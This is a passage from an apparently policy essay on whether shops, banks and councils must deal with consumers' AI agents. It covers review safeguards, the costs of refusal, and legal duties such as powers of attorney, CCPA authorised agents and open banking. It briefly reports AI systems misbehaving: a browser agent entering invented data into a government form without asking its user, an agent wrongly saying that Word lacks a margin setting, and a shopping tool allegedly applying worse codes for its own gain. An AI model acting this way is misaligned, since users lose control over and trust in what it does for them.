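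Voters can object too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and for leaving out political conflict. The state laws on AI refusals support this criticism, since both Republican and Democratic states have wanted to limit AI in insurance. But Norman and Tahir report that the Trump administration is seeking to override state regulation of AI, so this resistance may not last. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and organise against it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that gain from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

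Agents could give more influence to people who now have little. In one evening, the parents' agent could write the appeal, complain to the regulator and look for other families who received the same refusal. This is a good answer to the claim that people will lose their deliberate influence. It does less to protect their indirect influence, because an appeal written by AI does not make the insurer need the family any more. The agent's work also helps only if someone with the power to change the decision has to take notice of it.

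The argument is more convincing as an account of what an institution loses when it loses its staff than as a forecast of catastrophe. It gives legislators a good reason to create firm duties towards people now, while governments and companies still depend on them.

### Whether safeguards survive high volume

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the decision. UK law now allows more automated decisions but keeps the right to human intervention. It treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

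A high volume of cases makes that involvement harder to maintain. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each case can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so an insurer with 10,000 refusals a day would need 209 doctors. At 30 seconds a case, it would need 11. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, though Cigna disputed the report. If a law requires only a doctor's approval, that approval could therefore become a formality.

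Human review is more likely to work if insurers use it only for refusals. Stanford Law School describes a proposal to automate clear approvals, which would leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. If an insurer approves 93% of requests, its doctors would need to review only the other 7%. A regulator could also require reviewers to record which evidence they read, and could check how long they spent.

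A right to human contact is different because the person who answers may have no power to change anything. Since June 2026, EU consumers who buy financial services online have been able to ask for a person when the company uses a chatbot or similar tool. The European Commission's 2024 review of digital consumer law identified the lack of an equivalent general right in other sectors as a gap. For example, a tenant whose heater breaks could be unable to get past the retailer's chatbot.

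The right to speak to a human could also fail if too many requests come in, since AI agents can ask for a human with little effort and hold a place in the queue for hours. Companies could limit each customer to one callback per dispute and check that the customer, not an agent, answers. The employee who calls should be able to reopen the case rather than only repeat what the chatbot said.

Staff can also check a random sample of decisions. If a share $q$ of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one error is

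$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 2% of an insurer's decisions are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including an error, whether the insurer made ten thousand decisions or ten million. Sampling therefore handles high volume better than any other safeguard here. It also covers refusals that nobody appealed, which success rates on appeal leave out.

But sampling doesn't help a child whose case isn't in the sample, unless the insurer reopens similar cases when it finds an error. It can also miss rare errors. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the same sample has a 14% chance of including an error. Staff should therefore take separate samples for groups that the system may treat badly. Odu describes an appointment scheduling system that produced 33% longer waits for Black patients, which an overall average could hide.

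Finally, an institution can keep a channel that people can use without an agent, such as a short form, a telephone line or a counter. This protects people who can't use AI or don't trust it. Agents may flood the form too, but a short form is quick to process. The telephone line and the counter need staff who work only there, because the institution will otherwise be tempted to move them to the online backlog. A regulator could test whether the channel works by comparing its waiting times and success rates with those of cases submitted by agents.

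## What refusal costs and who bears it

How much harm each refusal does depends on what the tenant does next. The tenant still needs a heater if the retailer blocks their agent, and still wants help with heating bills if the council blocks agents from its website.

| What the tenant does | Cost at the retailer | Cost at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | Perhaps half an hour | Perhaps an evening of forms and uploads |
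| Goes to a competitor | Any difference in price or delivery | No competitor exists |
| Uses the institution's own agent | Advice that may favour the retailer | Help with the form, but probably not with arguing against the council |
| Gets a human to help | A fee, or a relative's time | A fee, or a wait for free advice |
| Conceals the agent | The account, if the retailer notices | Possible delay while the council checks who applied |
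| Gives up | A cold flat | The whole award |

A refusal does less harm when a competitor accepts agents. If a shop refuses a tenant's agent and another shop accepts it but charges £3 more for the same heater, the refusal costs the tenant about £3 and the first shop loses a sale. Changing banks is more work, because the tenant also has to move wages and bills, and it doesn't help if the other banks refuse agents too. If the council refuses agents, the tenant can't switch to another council without moving house.

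The institution's own agent may be free, but it works for the institution. Bartholomew (2026) notes in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* that the software company Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell". Mastercard reports that its shopping assistant turns visitors into buyers at a rate 15% to 20% higher than ordinary search. Some of those extra buyers may have found what they wanted, so the figure doesn't measure harm. But a shop's assistant has little reason to mention that a rival sells the heater for less. The tenant would also have to explain the same situation to separate assistants at the shop, the bank and the council.

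Human help is seldom worth paying for on a small purchase. A helper who charges £20 an hour and takes half an hour would have to save the tenant more than £10 on an £80 heater. Using an agent secretly costs less, but it puts the account at risk and weakens the tenant's position if something goes wrong. It also means a ban burdens people who obey it more than people who ignore it.

### Who gains most from delegating

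Many shoppers would lose nothing if every shop refused agents. Bartholomew cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which most consumers said they wouldn't want an agent to complete a purchase by itself, and points out that people enjoy choosing gifts and looking forward to what they have bought. Few people enjoy filling in benefits forms, so applicants would probably lose more if a benefits office refused agents.

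Researchers call the work of dealing with an institution "administrative burden" and divide it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out what help exists and who qualifies, compliance costs from forms, documents and deadlines, and psychological costs from the strain of repeated contact, such as explaining a case to each new official. Schmitz and colleagues match each kind to tasks an agent can do, from summarising the rules to chasing a late reply. A UK government team, in alphagov's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, wonders whether agents could take on all three and so reduce unequal access to services. Companies impose these costs too. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), which examines the accessibility of safety controls on Facebook and X, describes people repeating gestures, starting again and asking for help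 because they couldn't tell what a control would do.

If the council's website blocked a tenant's agent, the agent could still explain the refusal letter and draft the objection, but it couldn't fill in the online form, attach payslips or check for a reply. Refusal therefore mostly leaves people with the compliance costs.

In the simplest economic model, a person makes a request if

$$pB > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $B$ is what success is worth and $c$ is the cost of asking. Suppose an objection has a 30% chance of winning £150, so it is worth £45 on average. If it takes three hours and the tenant values an hour at £10, it costs £30 and is worth making. A blind tenant who needed 2.28 times as long would spend almost seven hours, or £68, and would do better to give up. An agent would therefore matter most to people who find the process hardest, even if their claims are no stronger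 than anyone else's.

The 2.28 was measured on much shorter tasks. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each did 60 everyday computer tasks, such as adding a frying pan of a given size to a Walmart basket. The sighted group took 92 seconds on average and succeeded 99% of the time. The blind and low-vision group took 211 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time. All eight blind or low-vision participants failed a task that involved recording part of the screen, which every sighted participant completed by dragging the mouse.

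That shows how much an agent could save, but not that agents do so reliably. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 78% of the time, less often than the blind and low-vision participants. When the researchers restricted it to the keyboard, as most screen-reader users are, its success rate fell to 42%. The keyboard result matters to someone who wants to follow what the agent is doing and take over when it goes wrong.

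*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied eight blind people who used an agent for their own work over three weeks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and partly completed another third. In one case it wrongly reported that Microsoft Word had no setting for custom margins. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so current agents would probably do better. The studies also covered mainly ordinary desktop software, and some of the blind participants avoided giving the agent banking tasks or passwords, so a bank's refusal would not affect them until they trusted an agent enough to want to use one there.

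*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a low-vision engineer who also had problems with control when he used Perplexity's Comet by voice. He liked how fluid the conversation was. But Comet put invented data into a form on a public administration website without asking him, and on a shopping site it chose a product option he didn't know existed. We can't tell from one person's session how often this happens, but it is a good reason for an agent to read a form back to its user before submitting it.

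The evidence is thinner for people with little time and for people working in a second language. *Agentic AI and consumers* does not measure how much harder friction is on households that are short of time. Second-language speakers plausibly gain most from having the rules explained in their own language, which an agent can often do without the institution's permission. A study like the one by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, in which second-language speakers completed official forms with and without an agent, would show how much they lose when an institution blocks agents from the form itself.

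### Van Loo's case that businesses suppress consumers' tools

Van Loo (2026) argues in *Consumer Agents* that businesses have used lawsuits and technical barriers for decades to stifle software that works for their customers. On this view, the blocks on shopping agents are the latest example.

PriceZombie showed shoppers how a product's price had changed and whether waiting might save money. Amazon supplied it with data, then cut it off after realising it showed past prices. The start-up reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days and soon closed. AutoSlash rebooked customers' hire cars when prices fell, until leading rental companies denied it access.

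Social networks acted in similar ways. Friendly let Facebook users filter their feeds by keyword, but Facebook warned Friendly's users that their accounts might be restricted and changed its site in ways that broke some of Friendly's features. Unfollow Everything emptied a person's Facebook feed with one click. Facebook threatened its developer with legal action and shut the developer's account. Block Party, which let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet, failed after Twitter ended its free access.

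Van Loo traces the gap in the law to the 1930s, when Congress protected stockbrokers' access to exchanges and unions' ability to represent workers. The consumer law of 1938 dealt only with the buyer and the seller. That was understandable because few shoppers had anyone to represent them, and hiring a person to help would have cost too much for most purchases. Software now makes it cheap to compare prices, even for groceries.

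These cases show that suppression happens, but not how often. Several rely on accounts from the tools' makers or users, and Van Loo acknowledges that no study has established how many start-ups such threats affected. Not every blocked tool was harmless. Power Ventures, which Van Loo counts among the victims, sent promotional messages to users' friends.

Van Loo suspects that companies' privacy and security arguments are often pretexts, because the companies give many partners access while blocking tools that could send customers elsewhere. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can hold a partner to a contract, which it can't do with an outside developer who hasn't signed one. Facebook also had reason to be cautious after paying a $5 billion fine for privacy violations connected to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained users' data through an outside app.

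Van Loo collects estimates of how much consumers lose to confusing prices and choices. The last column below is an inference about what an agent would need to see to help.

| Market | Estimated loss | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | Up to 15% of the price, depending on how search works | Search results |
| StubHub tickets | 21% higher spending when fees appear late | The final price at the checkout |
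| Computer accessories online | About 6% above the competitive price | The price including delivery |
| Mobile phone plans | 8% from choosing the wrong plan | The customer's past usage |
| Medicare drug plans | About 30% more for prescriptions | The patient's list of medicines |
| US car insurance | $1,138 per driver a year from search costs | Personal details and quotes |

A company that blocks agents can withhold much of this information. But the figures measure what consumers lose to complexity, and a refused agent would have recovered only part of that loss. Sellers would also adapt, for example by inventing fees that agents overlook.

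Studies of what happens when outside tools get access are more relevant. After Israel required retailers to share their prices digitally, prices fell by an estimated 4% to 5%, which would be £3 to £4 on the tenant's heater. The study could not establish whether comparison tools caused the fall. In the UK, small businesses and consumers with strong credit became more likely to get loans after banks had to share customers' data with other firms. This suggests access alone may not help the people who need it most.

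Van Loo and three co-authors also ran an experiment in which people spent real money on gift cards. In preliminary results, the most aggressive late fees made participants overpay by about 13%, and a digital assistant that pointed to a better deal roughly halved the average overpayment. The assistant only gave advice, so the experiment provides little evidence of what people lose when a shop lets agents look but not buy.

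### Unequal agents and selective admission

When an institution admits only approved agents, the burden of refusal falls on people who don't have one. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of advantage: whether a person can get an agent, how good the agent is, and how many they can run.

Approved lists favour large suppliers, which makes it harder to get an agent that works. If the only agent that works well in the tenant's first language comes from a small supplier, few shops will accept it. Sharp and colleagues call the cloud providers, platforms and banks that control agents' access to other systems "gatekeepers", because an agent without that access can only give advice.

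Approval can also make an agent less loyal to its user. Van Loo points out that a tool that depends on a large company for data or revenue is at risk whenever its advice threatens that company's profits. PriceZombie is an example. A supplier that has spent a year winning a retailer's approval may hesitate to tell the tenant to buy elsewhere.

Even among approved agents, the better ones cost more. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal, because suppliers charge extra for stronger reasoning, greater reliability and more tools. A property company could also run an agent for each of its 500 flats to challenge every tax valuation, while a tenant can afford only one. People with few other sources of help are likely to depend more on their agents, so they suffer most when an institution suddenly withdraws access.

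These gaps do the most harm when people compete. In a negotiation or a rush for scarce tickets, the person with the better agent may win at someone else's expense. But when the tenant claims heating help from the council, another resident's better agent does not hurt the tenant's claim unless the money is limited or the queue gets longer.

Refusing every agent wouldn't make people equal, because the rich could still hire lawyers and assistants. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequalities, and argues that agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over their users. A basic agent is certainly better than no help with a form, but it is harder to say whether it is good enough in a contest against an expensive one. Experiments have measured price gaps between strong and weak models, but Sharp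 and colleagues say automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are still largely unmeasured in real use. They suggest tracking who uses agents by income and place, and comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks.

### What refusal protects

The strongest reason to refuse agents is to prevent theft, but prevented thefts are hard to count. Schwab says it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents, but some or most of those agents may have been doing what the customer asked. Schwab could find out by asking the customer after each blocked attempt.

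Refusal also protects people from agents that serve someone else. A lawsuit accuses Honey, a shopping tool with millions of users, of promising to find discount codes but applying worse ones that earned it a payment. Before the 2007 mortgage crisis, many borrowers trusted brokers who earned more by steering them into loans with higher interest rates. Van Loo draws on this history to argue that the law should give agents access and demand more loyalty from them. A general ban is a crude answer to disloyalty because it also shuts out loyal agents and leaves customers with the seller's assistant.

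A successful agent can become expensive for businesses as well. Expedia and similar travel sites have charged commissions of 15% or more, and one study estimated that American Airlines lost $35 million to $40 million in three months after a fee dispute removed it from Expedia and Orbitz. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that customers may be unable to move an agent's memory of their preferences to a rival, and that relying on an agent for a long time may make them worse at noticing its mistakes. These dangers are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly argument and analogy.

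People without agents may get better service if institutions keep agents out. If a council releases ten home-visit appointments each morning, agents that check every second could take them all before anyone else has logged in. A ban would stop this if the council could enforce it. A daily draw among everyone who asked would also stop it, without penalising a blind tenant for using an agent.

Institutions are well placed to measure the effects of both accepting and refusing agents. A bank could accept agents, with a low spending limit, for a random half of the customers who ask, then compare the two halves on fraud, errors, complaints and time spent. It would need to report the results separately for disabled customers, because they could benefit greatly even if the average benefit was small.

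## Existing duties to deal with a representative

An institution that can refuse the tenant's software may still have to deal with a person or company acting for the tenant. US states make banks honour powers of attorney, California makes businesses process privacy requests from agents, and EU law makes banks open customers' accounts to licensed companies. Courts and public offices also have long-standing rules about who may act for someone else. Hardly any of these rules mention AI agents, so each case depends on whether the software itself, or only its supplier, fits the definition of a representative.

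### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document that gives someone authority to act for another person. Banks have often been reluctant to accept these documents because they may have to replace the money if they honour a forged one, and they usually lose very little by refusing a genuine one.

The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model statute from 2006 that roughly 30 US states have adopted in some form, makes it safer for a bank to accept a power of attorney and riskier to refuse one. Under Section 119, a bank that in good faith accepts an "acknowledged" power, meaning one the principal signed before a notary or similar official, may treat it as genuine and valid unless the bank actually knows otherwise. Section 120 makes a bank liable for refusing an acknowledged power without a good reason.

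Suppose the tenant lives in New Hampshire and has given a sister a power of attorney that covers banking. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Liability for Refusal to Accept Acknowledged Power of Attorney*, the bank has seven business days to accept the document or request the sister's certification of facts under penalty of perjury, a translation, or a lawyer's opinion. Once it receives what it asked for, it has five more business days to accept.

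The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) bars banks from requiring their own form when a customer's power of attorney already grants the needed authority. Under Idaho's rules, as given in USLegal's *What remedies are there if a bank will not accept*, the principal pays for any translation or legal opinion the bank requests, but the bank pays if it makes the request more than seven business days after seeing the document.

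The bank may lawfully refuse if:

- it would not have to carry out the transaction for the tenant in the same circumstances;
- the transaction would break federal law;
- it knows that the sister's authority has ended;
- she does not supply a certification, translation or opinion it properly requested;
- it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not cover the transaction;
- it has told adult protective services that she may be abusing the tenant, or knows that someone else has.

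If none of these applies, a court can order the bank to accept the power of attorney and pay reasonable legal fees, as FindLaw's *Liability for refusal to accept an acknowledged power of attorney* shows for Idaho. The fees matter because few people would hire a lawyer over a $300 transfer without a chance of recovering the cost.

Some states weakened the duty when they adopted it. Casemine's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* gives Alabama's version, which replaces the seven days with "a reasonable time", so a customer there would have to argue about what is reasonable before proving that the bank was late. The West Virginia Legislature's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged statutory form power of attorney* covers only powers that follow the state's standard form or meet the rules for military ones. A clerk can check a familiar form quickly, but people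 whose lawyers wrote something different lose the protection.

The uniform act defines an agent as a person, which includes a company but not a computer program. The tenant could therefore in principle appoint Meta, but not Muse. Meta would be unlikely to agree, because an agent under the act must act in good faith and, unless the document says otherwise, loyally for the principal's benefit. AI suppliers tend to disclaim responsibility in their terms.

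The sister could ask an AI agent to help her, but the act would not necessarily require the bank to accept the agent's login. If the bank bars all its customers from using outside agents, it can rely on the first ground in the list to bar hers. She has a right to roughly the same treatment as the tenant, who has no right to use an agent either.

### Authorised agents in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people find out what data a business holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the business from selling it. They can make these requests through an "authorised agent", which may be a person or a business.

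The proof a business can require depends on what the agent asks for. To stop the sale of data, the agent needs only the consumer's signed permission. If the agent asks for a copy of the data or its deletion, the business may also ask consumers to verify their identity or to confirm that they authorised the agent. It can't require these extra steps if the agent holds a power of attorney under California's probate law. The distinction between types of request is sensible, because a false opt-out does little harm but a false request for a copy could give a stalker someone's address.

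Businesses have 15 business days to act on an opt-out and 45 calendar days, extendable to 90, to answer the other requests. They may refuse if the agent has no signed permission, if they cannot verify the consumer's identity where the law allows them to check it, or if they have a documented, good-faith belief that an opt-out is fraudulent. Consumers cannot sue over an ignored request and must rely on the state's attorney general or its privacy agency to seek a penalty.

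Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products and advocates for consumers, tried the system in October 2020. *On Operating a Do Not Sell Authorized Agent Under CCPA*, its report on the trial, explains that volunteers signed a simple permission letter and the organisation then asked 21 companies to stop selling the volunteers' data. MediaPost's *Companies Fall Short Of Compliance With California Privacy Law, Consumer Reports Finds* reports that there were 124 volunteers and that each company received ten requests. The companies included Amazon, AT&T and Starbucks.

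MediaPost reports that only 54% of the companies confirmed they had stopped selling the data. That percentage does not correspond to a whole number out of 21, so it may be a share of the requests. Companies that did not confirm could still have complied. Consumer Reports asked regulators to make companies report when they honour a request, which would have shown which ones did. The companies had some excuse for being unprepared, since the detailed regulations had taken effect only that August.

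One obstacle was that companies had not built a way for agents to reach them. In Consumer Reports' *Acxiom Opt Out Correspondence* (2021), the data broker Acxiom explained that its request portal was not designed to support opt-outs by agents. Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, a service that automates consumer complaints, had similar trouble. He told Consumer Reports that many companies tried to comply, but with others "every day it's like an arms race".

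In autumn 2021, Consumer Reports moved on to requests for copies of people's data, for which businesses may ask for more proof. It sent 204 requests to 21 companies on behalf of 104 people, 15 of whom had given it a power of attorney, according to its *On Authorized Agents*. Its later app, Permission Slip, had sent requests for hundreds of people by the time Consumer Reports published *An Early Look at How Companies Handle CCPA Requests*.

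Enforcement was slow enough that a company could have concluded it was safe to ignore agents. In January 2023, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to businesses with mobile apps that might be breaking the law. Consumer Reports noted that some had failed to process requests sent through agents, including Permission Slip. In March 2025, more than four years after the first trial, the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because the company made people confirm directly that they had authorised an agent to opt out for them, which the law does not allow.

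California has since made agents less necessary for dealing with data brokers. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to every registered broker through a state website, and since August the brokers have had to collect those requests at least every 45 days.

An authorised agent must be a person or a business, so Meta could be one but Muse cannot. The tenant could also have an AI agent write the request and then send it in the tenant's own name, which would make it an ordinary consumer's request. Similarly, the law treats the browser signal that tells websites not to sell a user's data as coming from the user, so that duty applies without the software being a representative.

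### Bank accounts in the EU and the US

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, requires banks to deal with outside companies that read customers' payment accounts or start payments from them. Britain adopted the rules as an EU member and has kept them. In the US, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a narrower rule, *Personal Financial Data Rights*, in October 2024 under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation. A court has stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule.

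| | EU directive | US rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank must provide | Account information and a way to start payments | Information only, though this includes the account numbers needed for a payment |
| Who may represent the customer | A company that a financial regulator has licensed or registered | A person or company that follows the authorisation steps |
| Proof | A certificate identifying the company, and the customer's own authentication | The customer's and company's identities, a signed authorisation, and the data it covers |
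| Speed | As good as the bank's own online service | A proper response to at least 99.5% of requests each month |
| Grounds for refusal | Evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access | A specific risk, if the bank treats everyone consistently |
| Charges | The bank cannot insist on a contract, so basic access is free in practice | None allowed |
| Remedy | Action by the financial regulator | Action by the CFPB |

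Under the European rules, a licensed company could send the bank the tenant's £300 transfer, and the bank would have to treat it like an order from the tenant. The tenant would normally have to authenticate each payment, which removes much of the benefit of an agent that works alone. Banks may waive this requirement for transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank, so the bank could let the transfer go through while the tenant is at work.

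But the savings account might not count as a "payment account". In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that an account does not qualify if the customer can pay money in and take it out only through a linked current account, which is how many savings accounts work.

The directive also requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment first, then lets it recover the money from the company that initiated the payment if that company was at fault. The company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee so that it can cover such claims, which addresses much of the banks' worry about rogue agents.

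European banks still made access tedious, and in 2020 the European Banking Authority warned them against practices such as making customers type in their account number by hand or authenticate more often than necessary. Britain did better, probably because its competition authority had ordered the nine largest banks to pay for a common technical standard. By mid-2025, more than 15 million people and businesses there were using such connections.

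The American rule protects better against this kind of friction. Under CFPB's *Third party authorization; general*, a company becomes an "authorised third party" by giving the customer a disclosure, certifying that it will follow the rule's limits on using data, and obtaining the customer's signed consent. The bank may ask the customer to confirm which accounts and data the company can see. But it breaks the rule if it asks through a channel the customer does not normally use, knowing that an answer will take a long time. If the bank turns a company away, it must also record the reason and tell the company what it was.

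Banks must build a channel for outside software, and a company cannot use the customer's password to enter it. The rule would therefore address the banks' main security objection to agents like Muse, but it would not let an agent order the bank to move money.

### Who counts as a bank customer's representative

The American rule failed on the first question, who counts as a "consumer". Section 1033 gives a right to the consumer, and the Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. Banks sued on the day the CFPB finished the rule, arguing that a data company dealing with customers at arm's length was none of these.

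The Financial Technology Association, which speaks for companies that want the data, replied that a representative is simply someone who acts for another. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge thought the banks would probably win, because agents and trustees owe loyalty to the people they act for and "representative", which is listed beside them, should mean something similar. The judge also found that the CFPB had probably failed to consider how several provisions together would affect the security of customers' data.

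The first reason is plausible but not overwhelming. If a representative must owe the same loyalty as an agent, it is hard to see why Congress needed both words. CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) requests public comment on this difficulty.

By then the CFPB, under new leadership, had told the court that its own rule was unlawful, and it later decided to write another. The largest banks' deadline had already moved from April to June 2026 when the court blocked enforcement in October 2025. *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reports that the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Its contents were not public then. After the banks blocked outside agents in October, Hunton still described the rule's status as unsettled.

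The proposal may let banks charge for data access. In its 2025 notice, the CFPB asked whether banks should be able to recover a reasonable amount and whether to cap it. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* suggests that fees could become the main point of dispute. Banks say they should not have to run an expensive service for other companies for free. The 2024 rule banned fees because a bank could set them high enough to keep competitors away.

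The court's order cites a cost to banks of up to $47 million a year, and the CFPB estimated that more than 100 million consumers had used this kind of access by 2024. That is less than 50 cents each a year, although not all of them use banks that the rule covers. A fee limited to about that amount would do little harm, but a fee that banks could set freely might make it unprofitable to compare savings rates for people with small balances.

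Neither system recognises software as the representative. The EU requires a licensed company, while the American rule requires a "person", which can be a company, that publishes its legal name and a registered identifier. An AI supplier could meet these requirements itself or work through a company that already does. If the Kentucky court's reading stands, a supplier that accepted a legal duty of loyalty to its users would have a stronger claim to be a representative than most data companies, but few suppliers accept such a duty.

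A tenant who runs an open-source agent on a home computer has no supplier that could be licensed. The American rule would at least have let that tenant download transactions in a file the agent could read. Europeans can ask for something similar under the GDPR, but the bank has a month to reply, which is too long to wait when managing a balance.

### Courts, tax offices and benefit agencies

Public bodies are often stricter about who may speak for someone than about who may see the person's file.

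| Body | Who may represent | What the body needs | Can a company be the representative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | A licensed lawyer | Admission to practise in that court | No |
| US tax authority (IRS), for arguing a case | Mainly lawyers, accountants and licensed tax agents, with exceptions for close relatives and some others | A signed form naming the individual | No |
| IRS, for seeing tax records | Anyone the taxpayer chooses | A signed form | Yes |
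| US Social Security Administration | A lawyer, or another person of good character who can give useful help | A signed appointment | No |
| Benefit tribunals in England | Anyone, with or without legal training | Written notice of a name and address | Often an advice charity acts |

These systems generally have no equivalent of the seven-day deadline for banks. A representative can start once the body has received the right form, and the body can turn away someone who is ineligible or has been disqualified. If it wrongly excludes a representative, the person being represented usually has to complain or challenge the eventual decision.

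US tax law gives a firmer right. Without a summons, an IRS officer normally cannot require a taxpayer to attend an interview alongside a qualified representative. But if the representative causes unreasonable delay, the officer can get a supervisor's permission to contact the taxpayer directly. That exception could suit AI agents well, because it lets an office bypass a representative that wastes its time without banning others.

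The main argument for requiring a named human is that a person can be held responsible for mistakes. In 2025, the High Court in London referred a homeless man's lawyers to their regulators after their papers in his claim against a council cited five cases that did not exist. Unlike a chatbot, the lawyers had professional reputations and licences to lose. A name also lets the office check that it is giving a confidential file to the right person.

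The case for requiring a qualified human is weaker, at least for benefits. England's tribunals let a friend or a charity worker argue an appeal, so legal training can't be essential there. In Germany's social courts, a lawyers-only rule would leave many claimants unrepresented because they can't find a lawyer. A tribunal could instead ask for a person or organisation to take responsibility for what the agent files.

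For now, AI agents cannot represent anyone before these bodies, and in most of the forums in the table their suppliers cannot either. In 2023, DoNotPay planned to have an AI feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after Browder reported threats from state bar officials. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer", which it had not tested against a human lawyer's work.

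People may usually represent themselves, which makes the exclusion less severe. The tenant can have an agent explain the council's decision, draft the objection and prepare answers to likely questions. The tenant then signs the objection and does the talking.

### Adjustments for disabled people

Disability law is the most likely way to make an institution accept an AI agent it would otherwise refuse. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, when a rule set by a service provider or public body puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the organisation must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. It may also have to provide an "auxiliary aid", and cannot charge the disabled person for it. The act does not specify that the help must come from a human.

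Suppose a council bans AI agents from filling in its online form, and a blind tenant asks to use one. The tenant would have to show that the ban causes a real disadvantage. The finding that blind and low-vision people took more than twice as long over ordinary computer tasks would help, but evidence from the council's own form would be better. The law requires no particular kind of proof and sets no deadline in days, although service providers must consider disabled users' needs in advance.

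The council could reply that it has made the form work with a screen reader, or that a trained member of staff will complete it by telephone. Either might be enough, because the duty is to remove the disadvantage as far as is reasonable, and the tenant can't insist on a particular remedy. The offer of telephone help would fail if staff took three weeks to call back and the tenant had no heating. A bank could more easily justify refusing a shared password than refusing an agent that can only read balances.

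If the council refuses unreasonably, the tenant can sue in the county court, normally within six months, and claim compensation, including for injury to feelings. The tenant does not have to wait for a regulator, but a court case is a slow way to get a form accepted. How judges would treat an AI agent is still uncertain.

American law has already dealt with a similar problem on the telephone. A deaf person can call through a relay service, in which an operator reads the caller's typed words aloud and types the reply. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require businesses, including banks, and public bodies to answer relay calls as they answer other calls, even though the operator may hear an account number or a password. Federal rules require operators to keep the conversations confidential. Some services that caption calls now use speech recognition with no operator.

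American institutions already accept calls in which a relay service uses software to pass on what the customer chooses to say. An AI agent may choose the words and make the decision itself, so the precedent is strongest for an agent that reads out a form and enters a tenant's answers. It is much weaker for one that decides which benefits to claim.

### Why some duties work better than others

A duty to accept representatives seems to work best when institutions can do so safely. The uniform act protects banks that rely on a notarised power, and the EU directive gives them an insured company to pursue. The American data rule had security requirements but no comparable system for sharing losses. Banks complained that it left them to check other companies' compliance. Some of their resistance was surely commercial, but a clearer rule on losses would have removed one of their better arguments.

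The representative also needs somewhere to send the request. California law already gave people the right to use an agent in 2020, but Acxiom's portal made that right nearly useless. Britain's common banking standard and California's deletion website avoid this problem by giving everyone the same channel. These systems cost money to build, which is easier to justify for nine large banks than for every small shop.

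Deadlines help only if someone will enforce them. New Hampshire's seven-day deadline lets a customer know when the bank is late, and the risk of paying legal fees gives the bank a reason to meet it. California also had deadlines, but for years companies risked little by missing them. There has been no trial of powers of attorney like the one by Consumer Reports, though, so the evidence that banks actually comply is limited.

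Licensing gives banks a good reason to trust a company they have never dealt with, and it probably explains why Europe could require access to payments as well as data. But it favours suppliers that can afford lawyers and insurance, and it excludes a tenant who runs an agent at home. Signed permission from the user should usually be enough for reading a balance or opting out of data sales, where mistakes do less damage.

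## Proposals for a right to use an agent

Existing law seldom lets a tenant insist that a shop, bank or council deal with an AI agent. The European Law Institute's no-barrier principle would require traders to justify refusing an agent. A bill by US Senator Mark Warner would go further and create a right of delegation, under which an institution would have to deal with a person's chosen agent on the terms that apply to that person.

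### The no-barrier principle

The institute published the principle in 2023. A retailer could still refuse the tenant's agent, but not simply because it is software.

The institute accepts that a trader has good reason to restrict assistants that would overload its systems and to keep out bots that buy up tickets. EU law already forbids traders to resell event tickets they bought by using software to get around purchase limits. Small firms also get some relief, presumably because adapting a website could cost them more than the extra sales are worth.

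The overload exception would be the easiest one for traders to apply too broadly, because only they can see their server logs. A shop could not plausibly claim that one agent comparing heaters had overloaded its servers, but it might claim that all agents together had. A trader that banned agents without first limiting their requests should have to explain why a limit wasn't enough. The exception for small firms matters little to the tenant when large shops sell the same heater, but it matters more if the only firm that repairs the tenant's boiler is small.

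The institute's 2025 model rules put its ideas about digital assistants into draft articles, but traders have no duty to follow the no-barrier principle until a legislature enacts it.

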